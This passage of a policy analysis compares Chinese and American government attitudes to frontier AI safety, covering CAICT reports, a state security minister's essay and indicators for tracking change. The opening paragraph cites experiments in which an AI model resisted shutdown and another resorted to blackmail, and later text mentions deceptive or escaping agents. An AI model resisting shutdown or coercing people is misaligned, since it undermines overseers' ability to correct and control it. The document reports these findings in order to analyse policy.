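Ignorance of Western research doesn't explain the ranking. In January 2026 CAICT published another report, which cites an experiment in which an OpenAI model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the industry and public security ministries among its four authors' affiliations. The report notes that work on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice and carries large potential risks, but it still places AI that surpasses human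 intelligence in the distant future. It also says that governance worldwide has turned from large-scale risks to the practical ones that hold back industry, and presents this as progress.

CAICT's tests changed in a similar way. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI noticed that the institute's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. CAICT has since added a "frontier" category to its testing framework, so it may return to the earlier subjects.

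Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US and its tech leaders are*, links the low priority China gives to loss of control to its limited computing power. Many American developers fear that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have fewer chips and think that point is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. On this account, officials could be sincerely concerned about losing control of AI and still see no reason to slow its development.

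Confidence in the state may also matter. Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* that many in Beijing expect officials could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible.

### Influence abroad

Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, see Chinese AI diplomacy as a contest over whose rules other countries adopt, because those rules affect which companies can easily operate there. China's rules on training data, for example, require developers to check a sample of 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5% are illegal or "negative". Chinese companies already comply. If a government in Southeast Asia copied these rules, an American company would have to build a special version of its model, accept censorship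 or leave the market.

As evidence, Wong and Fedasiuk note that China reported making 505 proposals to the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many of them about AI and the internet. They also note that Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and agreed with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to launch an AI safety network. The US government, meanwhile, treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation.

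Analysts also point to China's interests abroad. Lu notes that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for international red lines on AI in 2025. She thinks China's leaders have a growing incentive to show such people that they share these concerns, particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. A commentary in The Straits Times, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says Beijing wants an equal say when governments set the standards.

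If the diplomatic explanation is right, China will say more about safety to foreigners than to its own officials, and will prefer promises that require little of it. Both predictions fit much of the evidence. The Action Plan that China presented in Shanghai devoted about three times as large a share of its words to safety as the AI Plus plan did, and CnAISDA's website was only in English.

But diplomacy can't easily explain why TC260 writes about deceptive models for Chinese developers, or why Zhou published his proposal in a Chinese academic journal. Wong and Fedasiuk show why China wants to shape AI rules, but not why it would choose to talk about loss of control. Their examples are mostly about content, data and infrastructure, not frontier safety, and rules that favour Chinese companies could spread through Southeast Asia without any diplomat mentioning that danger.

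### Political control and Chen Yixin's essay

Alex Colville argues, partly in response to Singer, that China and the West mean different things by safety. Singer saw "a surprising consensus" with foreign developers in the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024. Colville replied in his article for the China Media Project that ten of the 17 had also helped write the national standard that puts "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. He thinks the standard is a better guide to what the companies meant by *anquan*.

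He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. The third named some programmes but promoted official ones too.

The best evidence for Colville's view came a year later from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. On 13 September 2026 the magazine of the internet regulator published an essay by Chen, which Bloomberg called one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the risks fall into six groups, in this order:

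1. **Politics.** "Hostile forces" use generated text, images and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
2. **Cybersecurity.** AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software.
3. **Espionage and data.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. **Technology.** Some countries restrict access to advanced equipment in the name of national security.
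5. **Governance.** AI develops faster than laws and ethical standards.
6. **War.** Algorithms increasingly affect the accuracy of strikes and could decide battles.

This list includes neither loss of control nor biological weapons, although the introduction to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) mentions a warning that people can use AI to create weapons. Chen called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". He wanted a platform to monitor AI risks, as well as faster progress on laws that would cover both finished products and research and development.

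The essay appeared one day after Amodei's call to slow down and didn't mention it. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

Chen's job explains some of this. His ministry hunts spies and protects the party's rule, so he would probably put hostile foreigners first whatever the subject. The essay is strong evidence of the security service's fears, but weaker evidence of those of the government as a whole.

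Samm Sacks makes a broader objection in Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. She accepts that party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, but thinks foreigners who see nothing else miss the variety of views in China. A September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to the same internet regulator, covers attacks on power and health systems and the catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It recommends evaluating AI systems before deployment. Sacks adds that Chinese rules often follow public complaints. Taxi drivers in Wuhan, for example, protested against driverless cars and got the leadership's attention.

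Colville's chatbot test also can't show what regulators think about pathogens. A government can insist on the official line about Taiwan and also fear an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The party may have an extra reason to fear one, since a system its developers can't control would probably be outside the party's control too.

If political control is the main cause, one would expect Chinese regulators to be strict about AI that the public can talk to and relaxed about dangerous models inside a laboratory. The binding rules in force in 2026 fit this prediction well, but the draft cybercrime law and the planned agent standard fit less well.

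### Movement in Washington and London

One explanation is that Washington's position changed more than Beijing's. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" when they first asked to discuss AI safety. Beijing agreed later, after deciding that talking had little downside. Trump's officials then mocked the idea, and dialogue became impossible because the United States no longer wanted it. Washington became interested again after Mythos.

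Gewirtz's account fits a large American change, but it also shows Beijing going from refusing to talk to agreeing to, which is evidence against the idea that China stood still. China moved further in 2026, when Xi first warned publicly about loss of control of AI. The explanation works better in a weaker form, in which both governments changed but the American change was larger and easier to see.

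Rivalry with China was one reason for the change. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) explains that Biden's team saw AI as a race in which the United States could lead but perhaps never finish, so managing the risks along the way made sense. Trump's team thought one side would win the race. One of its advisers, Sriram Krishnan, wanted as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware. A safety rule that delays a product or an export mainly gets in the way of that goal.

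Companies also wanted fewer rules. CAICT's January report describes federal policy in 2025 as a response to industry's calls for deregulation, and Vance's speech in Paris could support that reading. The reading fits September 2026 less well, because by then the administration was more opposed to slowing down than some of the companies were. Amodei asked for a slower pace that month and other heads of American AI companies backed him, but Trump refused.

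A third reason was the belief that safety rules were a cover for censorship, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick expressed when he renamed the American institute. This belief helps explain which subjects the administration dropped. Werbach notes that it lost interest in bias and misinformation but kept federal work on cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He thinks the Biden and Trump policies have more in common than their language suggests.

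British motives are harder to establish. The government wanted investment and growth, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day that it renamed its institute. It also dropped bias and free speech from the institute's work. These were the subjects most likely to irritate Washington, though that may not have been the reason. CAICT described the British change as a turn from large-scale risks to practical ones, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's later warning about loss of control.

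If the contrast with China arose mainly because the United States changed its position, it should shrink whenever Washington takes frontier risk more seriously, even if Beijing does nothing new. It shrank somewhat in 2026, when the Trump administration arranged tests of American companies' models and proposed an incident channel to China.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are about different people, so several can be true at once. Chinese scientists can be worried while diplomats look for influence and the security ministry looks for enemies, and none of these groups controls American elections. Kendra Schaefer combines several of the explanations in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, where she argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

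A single policy can also serve several purposes. The monitoring platform that Chen wants could look for political rumours, foreign hackers or AI agents that have escaped from a test. Engineers who worry about AI agents would support it, the security ministry would run or use it, and diplomats could offer it to other countries as a model. Outsiders could therefore infer little about China's motives from the platform's existence alone and would learn more from a list of what it monitors.

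Evidence is most useful where two explanations predict different things:

| Explanations compared | What to look at | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Concern or diplomacy** | Whether China requires tests for help with biological weapons without advertising them abroad | A quiet but binding rule points to concern. |
| **Concern or political control** | What regulators do with a model that passes the content tests but could help someone make a pathogen | Blocking it points to concern, approving it to political control. |
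| **Concern or American movement** | Whether Chinese documents written for domestic readers say more about frontier risk than in 2024 | A clear rise points to concern. |
| **Diplomacy or political control** | Whether China drops its content rules from standards it promotes abroad when other governments object | Dropping them points to diplomacy. |
| **Diplomacy or American movement** | Whether Chinese safety proposals grew fastest in the bodies that Washington avoided | Faster growth there points to diplomacy. |
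| **Political control or American movement** | Whether China's rules on AI content became stricter after 2024 | Stricter rules point to political control. |

Researchers could investigate some of these explanations now, for example by repeating Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of domestic documents using texts written since April 2024. It is harder to test how regulators treat a dangerous model that passes the content rules, because they rarely explain why they approve a product, and a company that never tested its model for pathogen risks would have nothing to tell them.

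Restrictions on open-weight models would be ambiguous evidence that Beijing is concerned about safety. Rebecca Arcesati notes that the restrictions under discussion in 2026 might come from a wish to keep Chinese technology away from foreigners. If Beijing stopped a company from publishing its best model, supporters of the concern explanation would probably still claim the decision as proof. Analysts could better tell the two motives apart if they knew whether the company could still offer the same model to the public in China, and what tests it had to run first.

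## Indicators of whether the reversal will last

The best indicators of whether the change since 2024 will last are steps that require a government to give something up and are hard to reverse, such as passing a law that delays products it wants on the market. A government that only wants to look worried about frontier AI can give the same speech as one that is worried, but it is less likely to pass such a law.

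### Costly signals

CSET, the Georgetown University centre, describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. An example with invented numbers shows why the losses matter. Suppose any government gains 5 points from looking responsible about AI. A speech takes away 1 point, so every government gives one and outsiders learn nothing from it. A rule requiring long tests before release sacrifices growth worth 12 points. A government that fears a disaster expects 9 points of benefit from the tests, so its net loss from the rule is 3, which is less than the 5 it gains by looking responsible. A government without that fear would lose 12 points to gain 5, so only the worried government adopts the rule.

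CSET applies to AI four kinds of costly signal that Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished:

- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as when a government builds a testing laboratory.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
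- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Research into more interpretable models is an example, because it may also lead to better products.

Even when a government gives up a lot to adopt a safety measure, the measure can stop being a reliable sign of its intentions once the leadership changes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this "type shift". The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, but the same problem applies here. Biden's executive order may have been sincere, but Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. What the next leader would lose by undoing a measure therefore matters as much as what the government gave up to adopt it.

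### Ten indicators, ranked by cost

The table begins with the steps that would be hardest to take or reverse, though the order in the middle is debatable. "For" marks a change that would support the role-reversal claim, and "against" marks one that would weaken it. Each row is evidence only about the governments or companies it names, so a European fine wouldn't be evidence about the US government.

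| Indicator | Where to look | Early December 2026 | What would count | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Chinese rule requiring tests for catastrophic risk before release** | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | None | For: a binding rule that names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | End of 2027 |
| **2. EU enforcement against a frontier developer** | European Commission | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; no fine | Against: a fine or a market restriction on safety grounds. For: the Commission finds a serious breach and does nothing | 2 August 2027, a year after its powers began |
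| **3. US state frontier laws** | Congress.gov; court rulings | Three laws, none overridden | For: a weaker federal law replaces them. Against: all three take effect and Illinois audits begin | 3 January 2027; 1 January 2028 |
| **4. CAISI's budget and legal basis** (now CAISSI) | Congress.gov; federal budget | $10 million a year; no law of its own | Against: a law and about $80 million a year, the British level. For: closure or deep cuts | 3 January 2027; end of 2027 |
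| **5. Chinese safety standard for agents** | China's standards authority | In preparation since July 2026 | For: compulsory tests of the model for deception or escape. Permissions and records alone would count for little. | End of 2027 |
| **6. Danger tests published by Chinese developers** | Company reports; Concordia AI | Five of ten leading companies published any safety results in the year to May 2026 | For: eight of ten publish results on weapons or loss of control | Mid-2027 |
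| **7. US–China incident channel** | Both governments | Not operating in mid-November | Against: both confirm a test message or a real warning | September 2027 |
| **8. Safety work at WAICO** | WAICO; Chinese foreign ministry | No known safety programme or budget | For: a published programme with money and staff | July 2027, at the Shanghai conference |
| **9. Super Intelligence Force report** | White House | Not finished | Against: it recommends compulsory tests or incident reports. For: it warns only about regulation | About 1 February 2027 |
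| **10. Text of the Geneva AI summit** | Swiss government | A theme and two priorities | Against: Washington signs a text with a danger threshold. For: China signs such a text and Washington refuses | 21–22 June 2027 |

Beijing has announced no deadline for either of the two Chinese rules, so the dates given for them are only sensible times to check. The CAC's recent rules on human-like AI took effect about seven months after their draft was published. At that speed, a testing rule would need a draft by about May 2027 to be in force by the end of the year, so observers may have a good idea well before December whether it will be.

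A federal law that exempts stronger state rules could still end up overriding some of them. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let state laws stand if they are "more protective" than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide that. A company could argue in court that Illinois's yearly audits are different from the federal ones but no more protective, and the state might lose its audits even though Congress had meant to protect them.

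The seventh row counts against the claim because Washington proposed the channel. Both governments have already announced it, so another announcement would add little evidence. A test message that both governments confirm would be much better evidence, because it requires people on each side to be ready to answer.

### A Chinese testing rule and an American budget

Xi's public warning about "loss of control" constrains him only slightly. Foreigners would notice if China ignored the subject afterwards, but the warning was too vague to commit him to much.

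A compulsory test for catastrophic risk would require much greater sacrifices. The CAC would need people who can judge whether a model's answers about pathogens are correct and dangerous, which its censors aren't trained to do. Developers would have to wait for the results before releasing each new model. The sacrifice would be especially large for open-weight models, because a failed test could stop a leading Chinese model from being used around the world, and Beijing values the influence that such use brings. If the government wanted only to appear responsible, it could choose an easier measure.

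The rule could still become a formality, because Chinese regulators rarely explain their approvals and could stop enforcing it without telling anyone. The strongest evidence that the reversal will last would be regulators holding back a product because of a biological or loss-of-control test, with or without a formal rule.

In the United States, a House committee approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that a Republican-backed bill from the summer would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The bill's supporters hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

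That is very little money for the federal government, so the amount alone wouldn't show much commitment. The legal basis matters more. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could rename the centre and rewrite its tasks by announcement, but abolishing a centre created by law would take another law. The funding would be less secure, because a bill of this kind normally only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money separately. A later Congress could keep the centre in law but leave it with too few staff to test anything.

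A bigger budget also wouldn't oblige companies to cooperate. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked agencies to arrange for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would burden developers more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.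 A two-month wait would be a serious delay for a company whose competitors release several models a year. However, a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the law would burden developers much less if the NSA had too few reviewers.

### How two early predictions fared

In the week of the Paris summit, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that the mood around AI had shifted "and will shift again". His *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* argued that the consensus had been very different in each year since 2022, and he expected 2026 to differ too.

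Wildeford was right that the consensus on AI would change. In February 2025 Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and by November 2026 Trump was talking about guardrails. That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA. But Wildeford didn't say what the new consensus would be or what would prove him wrong, and opinion about AI changes so quickly that a forecast of change is fairly likely to be right.

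Some of his more specific judgements held up better than others. He expected India to repeat the Paris summit's omissions by default, and the New Delhi declaration contained even less about frontier safety. He also saw the frameworks that companies published before Paris as a sign that voluntary commitments were working, but a year later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He thought CnAISDA had a fairly technocratic focus on evaluating AI systems, but Singer and colleagues later found few signs that it would test any itself.

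In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the Paris summit a setback but saw hope elsewhere, including in the EU's draft Code of Practice. This turned out well, because the EU published the Code in July 2025 and most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter.

They also thought Britain and the EU might form an "AI risk management bloc", and they read Britain's refusal to sign in Paris as a possible defence of the Bletchley agenda. No such bloc has formed. Britain later signed the weaker New Delhi text and still has no frontier AI law to match the EU's. Another suggestion was to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for public benefits. The New Delhi summit didn't do this, and the published plans for Geneva don't mention it.

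The "winter" affected the summits, which have agreed on nothing substantial about frontier safety since Seoul, but it did not affect law or testing in the same way. Since Campos and Touzet wrote, the EU has gained powers to enforce its frontier rules, three American states have passed frontier laws, and the British institute's budget has grown. Tracking only the summits would miss most of these changes.

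### What could change Washington's course

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. Legislation on frontier AI therefore depends on either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

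He may consent to some of it. After the election he told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years just blocking bills, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. Shakeel Hashim of the news site Transformer predicted that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Hashim's forecast will have been wrong if no such bill has passed both chambers by the end of June 2027.

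National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident, partly because Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential race. For a broad law, this more cautious forecast seems more likely than Hashim's. But a narrow law on incident reporting could pass sooner, because the Super Intelligence Force is already considering a duty to report incidents.

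Oversight will change before the law does. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Compliance is voluntary for now, but from January the same leaders will be able to issue subpoenas.

The election result is weaker evidence of public concern about frontier safety than it looks. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the question combined the two subjects. A voter angry about electricity bills might support a ban on a local data centre and have no opinion about testing whether models can help make bioweapons. New members of Congress could satisfy that voter without passing any frontier safety law.

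The 2028 election is the largest known event that could change the US government's position on AI safety. A new president could end Trump's executive orders and the White House accord in January 2029, as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, and could replace them with something stricter or with nothing. Laws that Congress passes before then are much more likely to survive.

### What could change Beijing's course

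China has no comparable election date, so its likeliest turning points are harder to predict.

**A serious incident in China**, such as an AI agent shutting down payments in a large city for two days, would probably produce rules quickly. Chinese regulators often respond to public complaints, and they are already preparing a standard for agents that they could toughen. But they might hide the cause of the incident, leaving outsiders unsure whether the new rules were a response to a model that had escaped control or to an ordinary hacker.

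**Pressure on growth** would have the opposite effect. After ChatGPT, Beijing relaxed its approach so that Chinese companies could catch up, and it might do so again if the economy weakened. The target for spreading devices and agents falls due in 2027, around when the agent standard might be ready. If officials postponed or narrowed the standard to meet the target, outsiders could see that they had chosen growth over safety.

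**A Chinese lead in capability** could change policy in both countries. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese Communist Party tends to tighten control over technology when it feels strong, so a lead might bring stricter rules in China. Trump has said he accepts guardrails as long as they don't leave the United States well behind China, so the same lead could make Washington abandon them. This is the most plausible way for the two countries to trade places, but it isn't certain, because a leading China would also have more to lose by slowing down.

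**The dispute over chips** could end the current cooperation. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the recent American curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the relationship. If Beijing left the AI dialogue in protest, that wouldn't show it had stopped worrying about AI. The new Congress could well be stricter on both American developers and chip sales, which would strengthen frontier law at home but make the incident channel harder to keep open.

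### Two errors in measuring the change

Counting how often each government uses the word "safety" would be an unreliable way to track the change, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". A Chinese text that uses *anquan* ten times could contain "safety" ten times in one English translation and not at all in another.

The problem can arise even when both texts are in English. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical accounts of their September agreement. China's State Council uses "AI incidents" where the White House uses "SI incidents", so someone searching for "AI incidents" would find only the Chinese promise and might conclude that Beijing had acted alone.

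It is more reliable to count mentions of specific dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control (失控), in the original language. The documents should also be of the same kind. Differences between a Chinese speech to foreigners and an American budget would mostly reflect the type of document.

The second error is to treat a new name as a new policy. On 5 November the US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its name could be misread as describing a body for preventing loss of control. It is also separate from Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, so a careless count could include one body twice or credit either with the other's work.

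The error can also make a government look less careful than it is. Someone who judged Britain only by the removal of "Safety" from its institute's name would have expected the institute's work on loss of control to end, but that work continued. A better method is to compare an institution's budget, staff, tasks and legal powers before and after the change. If these are the same, the new name should not be taken as evidence that the government has become more or less careful.
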